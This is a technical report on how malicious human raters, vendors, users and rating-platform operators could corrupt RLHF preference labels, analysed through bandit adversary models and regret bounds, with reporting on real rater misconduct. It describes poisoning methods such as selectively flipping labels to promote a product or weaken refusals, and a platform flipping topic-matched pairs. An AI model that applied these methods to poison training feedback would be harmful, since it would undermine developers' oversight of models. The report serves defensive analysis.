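# Adaptive and oblivious adversary assumptions for malicious human raters in RLHF

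## How human ratings train a model and what an adversary model specifies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mainly on large language models, for which nobody can write an exact rule for a good answer but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of post-training, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the result.

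A rater is a person whose judgement is used in this training, such as a paid annotator or an ordinary user who clicks on the better of two replies. Honest raters disagree with one another and make mistakes. A malicious rater deliberately marks the worse answer as better, perhaps to make the model recommend a product or stop refusing a request. A separate mathematical literature covers how much harm a few such raters can do. Every theorem in it depends on an adversary model, which is a set of assumptions about what the malicious party can alter and what it knows at the time. For the same amount of falsified feedback, the guaranteed loss can differ between two adversary models by a factor that grows with the number of options.

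### From a prompt to an updated model

The process starts with a language model that already follows instructions. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the usual way of collecting feedback on it. The developer has the model generate several answers to each prompt in a set. A rater picks between two answers to the same prompt, and the record of that pick is a preference label. Some developers combine several raters' rankings before training on them, as described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026).

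To get from labels to numbers, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden reward r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the difference is 1 and the probability is 0.731. Out of 1,000 honest comparisons with this gap, about 731 favour A and 269 favour B. The natural logarithm of 731/269 is 1.00, which recovers the gap from the counts. If malicious raters flip 100 of the 731 labels that favour A, the tally becomes 631 to 369 and the estimated gap drops to 0.54. No single flipped label looks suspicious, because 27% of honest labels also favour B.

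In the classical form of RLHF, the developer next fits a reward model, a network that scores an answer to a prompt, by maximizing the probability of the observed labels under the Bradley-Terry formula. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy (a rule that assigns probabilities to answers, given a prompt), so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. A penalty keeps the policy near the starting model. In the notation of Han and colleagues, the policy maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's.

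Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. The policy that maximizes the objective just described has an exact formula, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training and π₀ the starting model. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in that difference because it depends only on the prompt. The developer can therefore train the policy directly on the labels. Each label raises the odds of the answer the rater picked over the one the rater rejected, relative to the starting model, so a false label raises the odds of the answer that should have been rejected.

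Some preference data involves no human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the DPO stage of OLMo 3, an openly documented language model. In 125,000 of the pairs used in that stage, the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model is automatically preferred to the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. Malicious raters have no labels to falsify in such data, so assumptions about them apply only to the part of a pipeline that people label.

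### One collection or many rounds

A developer can collect preference labels once, train on them and stop. Han and colleagues note that developers often assemble the comparisons in batches before annotation begins, because human labelling is expensive to coordinate and a fixed list makes coordination easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a single pass is rare in production, because developers keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the evaluation prompts.

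An attacker's task depends on when the answers are written. If the starting model writes them all before anyone labels them, no rater's label can influence what another rater sees. An adversary might still inspect the finished dataset before choosing which entries to falsify, which is possible only with a fixed collection. If feedback is collected in rounds, the labels from one round shape the model that writes the answers for the next. Early false labels then affect later comparisons, and an attacker who can observe those comparisons can adjust.

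### Bandits, regret and bounds

Theorists study feedback in rounds through the multi-armed bandit problem. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the basic protocol, which has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the learner, meaning the algorithm that collects the feedback and updates on it, picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward. It must find the best arm while losing as little reward as possible along the way.

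Regret measures the loss:

R(T) = μ* × T − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T))

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) the average reward of the arm picked in round t. Take two arms worth 0.8 and 0.6 on average. A learner that picks the worse one in 500 of 10,000 rounds has a regret of 500 × 0.2, or 100.

An upper bound is a proof that a particular algorithm's regret stays below some figure. For an algorithm that tries every arm a set number of times and then sticks with the apparent winner, the textbook's upper bound grows as T to the power 2/3. Algorithms that adjust their exploration to earlier results achieve a bound that grows as the square root of T. At T = 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are roughly 2,150 and 320. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm, or none in a stated class, can keep its regret below some figure. When the upper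 and lower bounds match, no other algorithm can achieve a better bound under the same assumptions.

Preference labels fit a variant of the bandit problem called the dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one won. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a version in which each round has a context, which in RLHF would be the prompt. It defines regret by adding up how far both chosen options fall short of the best one available for that context.

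A falsified label does not change how much honest people value an answer, so regret in RLHF should be computed from that value. Di and Gu (2026) define it this way in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, compute it from the corrupted rewards instead, which matters when comparing the two papers.

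*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) addresses a harder case, in which the adversary sets the rewards themselves and reacts to the learner's past choices. Ordinary regret then compares the learner with a rival who made different choices but met the same reactions, even though different choices would have drawn different reactions. The paper proposes policy regret to correct this comparison, and proves that no algorithm can guarantee that policy regret grows more slowly than T against every adversary with unlimited memory. Raters who can only falsify labels don't create this problem if the honest value of each answer stays fixed.

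### The four parts of an adversary model

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 comparisons from 200 raters, 500 from each. Six of the raters are malicious, and they falsify 300 of their 3,000 comparisons and answer the rest honestly. Malicious raters are then 3% of the workforce, but only 0.3% of the data is falsified.

An adversary model must specify what the six raters may change. The narrowest assumption is that they can only flip their own labels, as in the model of Di and colleagues. Broader models let the adversary change a numerical reward, or the outcomes of all possible comparisons in a round at once.

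An adversary model also has to specify how much the raters may change, which the literature measures with two counts. The falsified-label count, C, is the total corruption in the feedback the learner received. The exposed-round count, written C∞ or sometimes C′, takes the largest corruption that any choice by the learner would have triggered in each round, whether or not the learner made that choice, and adds these up over all rounds. Suppose the six raters have agreed to flip a label whenever one of the answers praises a certain company, and such a pair appears in one of every ten of their 3,000 comparisons. C is then 300. If such a pair could have appeared in any of the comparisons, all of them were exposed and C∞ is 3,000. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that C never exceeds C∞.

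An adversary model separately specifies what the adversary knows and when it must commit. The adversary may know the learner's algorithm, the record of earlier rounds, the probabilities with which the learner is about to choose, the pair it actually chose, or the label an honest rater would have given. It may have to commit before the whole process, before the learner's current choice, or after that choice. An adversary that knows more can usually commit later, but not always. The adversary of Lykouris and colleagues knows the learner's current probabilities but must commit before the draw.

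### One round under each adversary

The three standard adversaries differ in the order of events. In the lists below, the adversary may also be the rater, in which case the honest preference is what that person would have reported if they were not lying.

With an **oblivious adversary**:

1. Before the first round, the adversary draws up a complete plan: flip or leave alone, for every round and every possible pair of answers. It may know the learner's algorithm but has seen none of its choices.
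2. When the round comes, the learner draws a prompt and two answers.
3. The rater forms an honest preference between them.
4. The learner receives the honest label, or the reverse if the plan has a flip for that round and that pair.
5. The learner updates. The plan stays as it was.

With a **history-adaptive adversary**, following the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues but with labels in place of rewards:

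1. The learner uses the feedback so far to set the probabilities with which it will draw each pair.
2. The adversary looks over all earlier rounds, the current probabilities, and the honest label that each possible pair would get.
3. It decides, for every pair that might come up, whether to flip.
4. The learner draws the pair.
5. The learner receives the label, reversed if the adversary chose to flip that pair, and updates.

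With an **action-adaptive adversary**, as Di and colleagues define it for preference labels:

1. The learner draws a prompt and two answers.
2. The rater forms an honest preference.
3. The adversary, which also knows the history, sees the two answers and the honest label.
4. It decides whether to flip this one label.
5. The learner receives only the resulting label and updates.

These distinctions between adversaries matter only if the learner's choices are partly random. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains that an adversary that knows a deterministic algorithm can simulate its future choices before play starts, so committing early is no disadvantage. The bandit textbook gives a matching lower bound for problems where each round's loss is 0 or 1. For any deterministic algorithm, some oblivious adversary can cause a loss of 1 in all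 T rounds, even when the best arm has a loss of 1 in at most one round out of K. Noise in honest labels would make such a simulation inaccurate over a long run of RLHF, but a history-adaptive adversary has to predict only the next choice, which it can do if it knows the learner's deterministic algorithm. Language models normally sample their answers at random, so the last two lists remain different.

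*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing between the history-adaptive and the action-adaptive adversary amounts to choosing between the two counts of corruption. An action-adaptive adversary acts as though it had planned a response to every possible pair and then carried out the one for the pair that was drawn. Both adversaries can therefore be modeled as committing before the draw. Counting only the corruption carried out (C) reproduces the action-adaptive adversary, and counting the largest corruption planned (C∞) reproduces the history-adaptive one.

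Anyone who classifies raters by how sophisticated they seem will get this wrong. The six raters could choose their rule about a company before the first comparison, without knowing anything about the learner, so they are oblivious by the definition above. Yet a theorem that requires commitment before the draw covers them only at a budget of 3,000. To use the figure of 300, the developer needs a theorem that holds against an action-adaptive adversary.

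### Where the names come from and how they vary

The classification predates its use for corrupted feedback and goes back to *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994), first presented at a conference in 1990. The paper studies algorithms that must answer a sequence of requests one by one without seeing later ones. It judges an algorithm by its competitive ratio, roughly its cost divided by the adversary's cost of serving the same requests. The oblivious adversary writes the entire sequence in advance and serves it at the lowest possible cost. The two adaptive adversaries choose each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers. The adaptive online adversary must serve each request immediately, while the adaptive offline adversary may wait until the end and serve them all optimally.

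For a computer cache that holds 100 pages, a randomized algorithm can achieve a competitive ratio of about 5.2 against an oblivious adversary, while no deterministic algorithm can get below 100. This advantage disappears against an adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if a randomized algorithm guarantees a given ratio against that adversary, some deterministic algorithm guarantees the same ratio.

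*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) equates the "adaptive online" adversary with the history-adaptive one and the "adaptive offline" adversary with the action-adaptive one. The analogy is loose, because both of the older adversaries, online and offline, see only past answers and differ in how they serve their own requests.

Later papers also use these terms inconsistently. "Weak" means oblivious in one paper and history-adaptive in another. "Adaptive" nearly always means that the adversary reacts to the past, but a reader can easily think it also reacts to the current choice. Di and Gu use "adaptive" for an adversary that sets the true rewards from the history and "strong" for one that corrupts the observation after the draw.

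| Source | Oblivious | History-adaptive | Action-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | oblivious | adaptive online, adaptive offline | no counterpart |
| *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* | oblivious | adaptive | – |
| *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* | oblivious | non-oblivious | – |
| Lykouris and colleagues | – | adaptive | – |
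| Wang and colleagues | weak | medium, or "corruption" | strong, or "attack" |
| Liu and colleagues | – | weak, with C∞ | strong, with C |
| Di and colleagues | – | weak | strong |
| Di and Gu | – | weak (for corruption), adaptive (for true rewards) | strong |

Di and colleagues misdescribe the model of Lykouris and colleagues as one where the adversary sees the reward of the action the learner selected and the budget counts only changes to that reward. In the original, the adversary commits before the learner draws an action, and the budget counts the largest change to any arm. Anyone who borrows a bound should therefore take the order of steps and the definition of the budget C from the paper that proves it.

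## Establishing what raters, vendors and users see before they give feedback

The order of steps in a theorem has to match the order of the actual rating work. Leaked OpenAI documents show this work in unusual detail. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. A contractor picks a task on a dashboard and then sees the prompt, sometimes with a summary of the same user's past requests. The contractor summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers.

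### Reading the answers before judging them

Contractors read the model's answers before rating them. In bandit terms, these answers are the learner's current action, so a malicious contractor, like an action-adaptive adversary, can decide what to falsify after seeing that action. This is true even if the contractor has no access to the model's weights, code or training data. An oblivious rater would have to decide what to falsify before seeing any answers.

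Di and colleagues criticize a 2021 model by Agarwal and others in which the adversary sees the outcome of every possible comparison and must commit before the learner picks a pair. They argue that real adversaries commonly know which pair the learner selected, though they give no example. The procedure in Project Lily supports their point about timing. The older model also gives the adversary too much information about outcomes, because a person has an honest opinion only of answers they have read.

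How much the early look matters depends on how the rater uses it. Suppose one of the 200 raters in the running example clicks at random through all 500 comparisons. Each click has an even chance of reversing the honest label, whatever the answers are, so about 250 labels are false. The rater could have chosen which labels to reverse before seeing any answers, so the falsified-label count C and the exposed-round count C∞ are both about 250. If a rater instead picks the worse answer every time, all 500 labels are false and both counts are 500. The counts differ only when a rater reads the answers to select targets, as the six raters do with their rule about a company. A developer who lets raters read the answers first makes this selection possible and should assume that a competent attacker will use it.

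Ranking several answers at once also lets one rater falsify more labels at a time. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes the usual conversion, in which a ranking of N answers yields N(N−1)/2 preference pairs. With this conversion, reversing one ranking of four answers adds six false labels to the dataset, and a budget stated in labels should count all six.

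Some paid work runs in the opposite order. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows Katya, an unemployed content writer who found work at Mercor. Mercor is a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters and delivers their work to model developers. Katya joined several hundred people who wrote sample prompts, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. If a developer uses such criteria to score answers that its model writes later, their author committed before the learner's choice. A malicious author of criteria therefore fits the oblivious or the history-adaptive adversary. The budget has to be the exposed-round count, because one bad criterion can distort the score of any answer it applies to.

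### What a rater can learn about the model in training

Someone who sees the current answers does not necessarily know the learner's state, meaning its weights and the probabilities of its possible next answers. A history-adaptive adversary knows those probabilities and every earlier round, but a paid rater knows much less. In the running example, one rater has seen 500 of the 100,000 comparisons (0.5%), and six raters who pool their notes have seen 3%.

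Some raters don't know whose model they are working on. Katya's managers called the customer "the client" and never told her what the project was for. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* describes the same practice at other employers, which also warn workers not to talk about their assignments. But secrecy varies by project, and the contractors in Project Lily know they are rating ChatGPT.

Answers can still leak information about the state. Each answer is a random draw, so one answer reveals little about the probabilities behind it, but an ordinary user can ask the same question many times. If a claim appears in half of 100 answers, the user can estimate its probability at 50%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A paid rater whose 500 tasks contain 500 different prompts sees only a few answers to each. However, the user's estimate describes the deployed model, and the developer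 may already be training another one.

Public releases are the other way information leaks. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues note in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that providers periodically update their models on user feedback, so someone who gave false feedback can test a later version for its effects. That version will also reflect everyone else's feedback and any other changes the developer made. Katya would not have known which company's release to test.

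A theorem that holds against an action-adaptive adversary also holds against a rater who knows this little, because an attacker with less information cannot do more harm than one with more. However, the guarantee may be more pessimistic than necessary for such a rater.

### Access by party

The table covers five parties. Documents and news reports support the entries on prompts and answers, and most of the other entries are inferences from each party's role. A vendor or developer plants audit items, which are comparisons with known answers, to check raters.

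| | Single paid rater | Colluding raters | Data vendor | Ordinary user | Operator of a rating platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the prompt | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sees the answers before the label is final | yes | yes | yes | yes, often only one | yes |
| Knows the model version | seldom | seldom | sometimes | roughly, from the product | sometimes |
| Sees other raters' labels | only as a reviewer | within the group | yes | no | yes |
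| Can identify audit items | no | sometimes, by comparing notes | its own, not the developer's | no | those it administers |
| Sees the whole delivered dataset | no | no | yes, for its own delivery | no | yes, for data it hosts |
| Has the weights | no | no | no | no | only if it also trains the model |
| Knows the order of training | no | no | no | no | only if it also trains the model |
| Sees later releases | if it knows the client | if it knows the client | yes | yes | yes |
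| Chooses its tasks | sometimes | sometimes | assigns them | yes | assigns them |
| Writes prompts | on some projects | on some projects | through its raters | yes | can insert them |

If a developer publishes a model's weights, all five parties can have them after the release.

A single paid rater often does more than label answers. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by the vendor Scale AI, and for its competitors. Nearly all of them worked on language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating answers to prompts that other people had written. A rater who writes a prompt and then compares the answers influences which answers can appear, which the standard adversary models don't allow.

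Choosing tasks is another such power. In Project Lily, contractors pick a task before they see its prompt, which limits what they can gain by choosing. If a platform also let raters abandon a task after reading it, an attacker could skip every task that wasn't a target. In the running example, one in ten of the comparisons the six raters see includes an answer praising the company. If they could skip the other nine, all 3,000 of their comparisons could be targets, which would raise C from 300 to 3,000 with the same number of malicious raters. They would have to open about 30,000 tasks to do this.

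**Colluding raters.** Employers give raters ways to communicate with one another. Katya's project had a Slack channel with several hundred members. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes Slack channels where people working on OpenAI projects post examples of work and ask one another whether AI wrote them. Members of a malicious group could compare tasks in the same way on a private channel. If several of them received the same comparison, they could suspect that it was an audit item and answer it honestly, or agree on a false answer if they thought the developer was collecting several opinions. Pooling what they see gives the group more history and more labels, but each member can already see the answers on the screen, which is the most important access.

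A data vendor can inspect a finished batch before delivering it, so it is a sample-adaptive adversary, which sees the collected dataset before deciding which entries to corrupt. This gives it a large advantage over a group of raters who falsify the same number of labels. Six raters who falsify 300 labels must choose them from the 3,000 comparisons they receive, and they decide on each one without knowing what will come later. A vendor can search all 100,000 comparisons for the 300 that will do the most damage.

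Vendors also know a lot about their customers' projects and their own workers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes documents that Scale AI had left public. They covered at least ten xAI projects, including one with 700 prompts meant to improve conversation. Some files still carried Google's branding despite attempts to hide the customer's name. Spreadsheets listed contractors' private email addresses next to assessments such as "high quality" and "cheating". A vendor that wanted to hide false labels would know which raters the customer trusts.

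Hillel and colleagues define the attacker as an ordinary user who chooses the prompt and the feedback but has no access to the training data or the weights. The model always writes the answer. The user gives feedback only after reading the answer and can use the prompt to make a particular kind of answer more likely. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred such interactions were enough to change what a model asserted. The user often sees one answer with buttons for approval and disapproval, which corresponds to an ordinary bandit rather than a dueling bandit. A bound covers users who write their own prompts only if its proof allows the prompts to depend on earlier rounds.

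The operator of a rating platform runs the software that shows answers to raters and stores their labels. It can change a label as it arrives, which makes it action-adaptive, or change the stored data later, which makes it sample-adaptive. Some services also train the model. Entezami and Naseh demonstrate an attack by such a platform, which uses a classifier to find the entries on a chosen topic in a customer's preference dataset, reverses some or all of them, and trains on the result. They report no case of a real platform doing this. They also consider an attacker who alters an open-source training tool, and note that one such tool, TRL, has had more than 8 million downloads. An operator that controls training has the weights and sets the order of the data. It can also alter the trained model directly, so a limit on false labels offers little protection against it.

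### Spam, traded accounts and stolen data

Most documented misconduct by raters is motivated by pay. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an *Inc.* investigation into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Internal documents described contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text from chatbots. A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one team, and some banned workers came back by hiding their location with a VPN. Scale AI disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached a customer.

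Spammers who submit gibberish are easy to place in the theory. They don't read the answers, so they cannot select targets, and the two corruption counts are close together. Labels from a chatbot are harder to place. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot passes on its preferences, and if it favors longer answers, for example, the errors will depend on the pair. Raters who use the same chatbot will also make the same errors, so their labels can resemble those of a colluding group even though the raters have never spoken.

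This kind of cheating appears to be common. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" and that companies regularly dismiss them for it. Cox also obtained instructions for the people who review other contractors' work. According to the instructions, reviewers must not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or tell a suspect what raised suspicion. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and very fast work. Mercor told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. The instructions and these signs have now leaked, so a developer should not rely on its checks staying secret.

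Raters also trade accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market on Facebook and WhatsApp for accounts at Outlier and similar companies. Pay at these companies depends on the country where a worker registers. Workers in Kenya and elsewhere use European or American accounts and disguise their location with residential proxies, which route traffic through a home internet connection. Account owners take a share of the pay, half of it in one case. One seller claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day, and another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his.

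These people want to be paid, which gives them a reason to do acceptable work. One of them told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that poor work is what gets accounts suspended. The danger for the developer is that one person may control several accounts without recruiting accomplices, so a dataset from 200 accounts may come from fewer than 200 people. Someone with 40 accounts in the running example would handle 20,000 comparisons, a fifth of the data. Outlier says that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts.

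Outsiders can see what a vendor sees by breaking into its systems. Mercor confirmed a breach in spring 2026 that began when hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects software to AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. According to unconfirmed reports, the data also included customers' datasets. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach also exposed workers' biometric data and screenshots of their computers (OECD, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*,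 2026).

All three accounts describe theft, and none reports that anyone altered a label. A thief with a copy of the dataset knows as much as the vendor, but would need write access to the vendor's systems, or accomplices among the raters, to change what the vendor delivers. The breach does show that attackers can tamper with a widely used open-source tool, LiteLLM. The code they added collected passwords and other credentials. Entezami and Naseh imagine an attacker tampering with a training platform by the same route.

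### How much evidence of deliberate sabotage exists

Only one rater in this reporting admits to sabotage. The contractor, whom Cox does not name, has worked on models for several AI companies and sometimes chose the worst answer to damage the training. At other times the contractor paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. Cox does not identify the projects, and nobody has matched the statement to a dataset.

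Even this contractor was not trying to steer a model towards any particular behaviour. Choosing at random and always choosing the worst answer are both indiscriminate habits, for which C and C∞ coincide. None of the incidents involves a paid rater who picked out particular answers to promote a product, plant a claim or weaken a refusal. The choice of adversary model matters so much because of selective attackers. On this evidence, such an attacker is a possibility that follows from the access raters have, and nobody has documented one at a vendor.

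The evidence also doesn't show what share of raters are malicious. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, 科技迷M reports, and OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox. Dividing one admission by either figure would be meaningless, because people who talk to a journalist are not a random sample and most saboteurs would have no reason to confess. The 3% of malicious raters in the running example is an assumption, and a developer who needs a figure has to choose a cautious one.

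Motives for giving malicious feedback do exist. In a survey of American data workers reported by the union CWA, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. This is evidence of grievance, but most people with a grievance do their work honestly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who organize online to feed misleading material to future AI systems. They openly aim to sabotage these systems, but the article does not identify any of them as paid raters.

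The hiring process is unlikely to stop a determined attacker. *Heeaal leuke mensen! Haha!* (van Bergeijk, 2025) recounts how a recruiter for Outlier approached the Dutch journalist Jeroen van Bergeijk on LinkedIn, and how he then worked undercover as a trainer of AI models. His purpose was harmless, but an attacker could have answered the same message.

The checks that companies are known to use look for chatbot text and hasty work, so they would also miss a careful saboteur. Each of the six raters in the running example reads the answers properly and falsifies 50 of 500 labels. Suppose a reviewer rechecks 20 comparisons in which one answer's reward is higher by 1, so that honest raters pick it 73.1% of the time. On average, an honest rater would pick the better answer 14.6 times, and a rater who reverses a tenth of those labels would pick it 13.7 times. That difference is far smaller than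 the ordinary variation between two honest raters. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that selective sabotage is rare.

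## Picking the bound when numerical feedback arrives during training

Like an action-adaptive adversary, a rater who reads an answer before scoring it chooses the score after seeing the learner's action. How much a developer loses by assuming such an adversary depends on how many options the learner has and on which corruption count, C or C∞, the developer can limit. Theorists have worked this out most fully for feedback of one number per round, such as a click on approval (1) or disapproval (0) below a single reply. Labels that compare two answers need separate theorems.

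Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions of a model and wants to find the one people like best. Each version is an option, so K is 10. In every round, the learner picks a version, shows its reply to a rater and receives a score of 0 or 1. The 100,000 comparisons of the running example become 100,000 scores, and each falsified score adds 1 to C. The figures below omit constants and logarithms, except where a proof supplies constants, so they are useful for comparing bounds but do not predict an actual loss.

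### What a known budget costs

When all raters score honestly, the best possible worst-case regret for K options over T rounds grows as √(KT). For ten options and 100,000 rounds, √(KT) is 1,000. Corrupted scores add another term to the regret.

If the adversary has to commit before the draw and the learner knows C∞, the added term is of order C∞. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) obtains this term with an elimination algorithm, which tries the options in phases and drops any whose average score is clearly below the leader's. The algorithm gives the current leader extra rounds in each phase. These rounds add little regret, because the leader is usually close to the best option, and they reduce the corruption to a small share of the phase.

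No algorithm can improve on this order. Gupta and colleagues consider two options with fixed rewards of 1 and 0, and an adversary that swaps the rewards with probability one half in every round. The learner then cannot tell the options apart, so it can only guess and loses half a point per round on average. A budget of C∞ covers about 2C∞ such rounds, for a total loss of about C∞.

That adversary is oblivious because it never observes the learner. The elimination algorithm keeps regret to the same order against a history-adaptive adversary, so watching past rounds lets an adversary increase regret by at most a constant or logarithmic factor. A developer who is confident that corruption precedes the draw therefore does not need to find out whether raters can follow the training run.

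If the adversary acts after the draw, the added term is of order KC. Wang and colleagues prove the upper bound with another elimination algorithm, which uses a wider margin of error. An attacker with budget C can shift an average over N scores by at most C/N, so the algorithm adds C/N to the usual margin for an option it has tried N times. It therefore keeps an option that is worse than the best by a gap Δ until C/N has shrunk to about Δ, which takes roughly C/Δ extra tries. Each of these tries adds Δ to the regret, so each option adds about C in total, whatever its gap, and K options add about KC.

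The matching lower bound has a short proof, in which the adversary makes all options look alike until its budget runs out:

1. Imagine K possible worlds. In world k, option k always pays ε and every other option pays 0, without any noise.
2. Whenever the learner draws the option that pays, the adversary changes the payment to 0. Each change costs ε, so the adversary can afford C/ε of them.
3. Until then the learner sees nothing but zeros in every world and has no way of telling which world it is in.
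4. After (K/2) × (C/ε) rounds, at least half of the options have had C/ε draws or fewer, because there were not enough rounds to give more than half of them a larger number.
5. If the paying option is in that half, the learner has spent at least (K/2 − 1) × (C/ε) rounds on worthless options and lost ε in each. Its regret is at least (K/2 − 1) × C.

With ten options and 300 falsified scores, the loss is at least 1,200, and ε cancels out. A randomized learner can at best halve the expected loss, because at least one option must fall in the neglected half with probability one half or more.

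If the adversary in the same example has to commit before the draw, it must plan to set the rewarding option to zero in every round, because the learner might draw it in any of them. Each planned change counts towards C∞ even if the learner draws something else, so the budget lasts for C∞/ε rounds. The learner can lose at most ε in each of those rounds, or C∞ in total.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a given budget does K times as much damage by acting after the draw as by acting before it. This is correct for a fixed budget, but the same group of raters may not have the same budget under both counts, because C is never larger than C∞ and can be much smaller.

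### Why a hidden draw protects the learner

Suppose the learner picks one of the ten versions uniformly at random in each of 10,000 rounds, so each version gets about 1,000 rounds. An adversary with a budget of 300 wants to make the best version look worse. If it has to commit before each draw, it can plan to falsify that version's score in 300 rounds, but the version comes up in only about 30 of them, which shifts its average by 0.03. If the adversary acts after the draw, it can wait until the version comes up and falsify 300 of its 1,000 scores, which shifts the average by 0.3. The learner would then have to try every version 10,000 times to bring the error back down to 0.03.

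Gupta and colleagues prove a general bound for corruption planned before the draw. Over a phase of N rounds, such corruption shifts any option's average by at most about 2C∞/N, on top of ordinary sampling error. The bound does not depend on how many times the option was tried, because an option drawn less often also receives less of the planned corruption. Corruption chosen after the draw can shift the average of an option with n tries by up to C/n, and extra rounds for the leading option do not reduce that shift for the others.

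Many bandit algorithms are even more vulnerable because they divide each observed score by the probability of drawing that option. This keeps their estimates correct on average when raters are honest. But if the learner draws an option with probability 0.01, every observed score for that option is multiplied by 100. If an adversary commits to falsifying the option's score by one point before the draw, the change takes effect with probability 0.01 and then shifts the estimate by 100, which averages to one point. Di and Gu describe how an action-adaptive adversary exploits the division by waiting until the learner draws the rare option, so that each point of falsification shifts the estimate by 100.

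Lykouris and colleagues use the hidden draw in another way. They run several copies of an elimination algorithm and choose at random which copy handles each round. When C∞ is 3,000, a slow copy that handles one round in 3,000 receives one corrupted round on average. This copy learns slowly but reliably, and it can eliminate options that the faster copies have kept. Wang and colleagues point out that corruption after the draw removes this protection too.

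A theorem about hidden draws still applies to human raters, who see the draw when they read the reply, if the budget is C∞. Liu and colleagues proved that an adversary that waits for the draw is equivalent to one that lists its response to every option beforehand. The largest entry in each list counts towards C∞.

In the example with ten versions, the six malicious raters might lower a score whenever a reply recommends a competitor of the company they favour. In each round they handle, the largest entry is 1 if any of the ten versions would have produced such a reply, and 0 otherwise. The developer can therefore compare the history-adaptive bound at C∞ with the action-adaptive bound at C and use the smaller.

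### When nobody knows the budget

The algorithms for a known budget need C or C∞ as an input, and a developer seldom has a reliable figure. This hardly matters when corruption happens before the draw. Liu and colleagues observe that EXP3.P, a standard algorithm for rewards that an adversary sets, achieves regret of order √(KT) + C∞ without knowing C∞. EXP3.P keeps its regret on the scores it receives to about √(KT), even if a history-adaptive adversary made up all of them. Putting the honest scores back changes the learner's total and the best option's total by at most C∞ each, so the regret on honest scores is at most about √(KT) + 2C∞.

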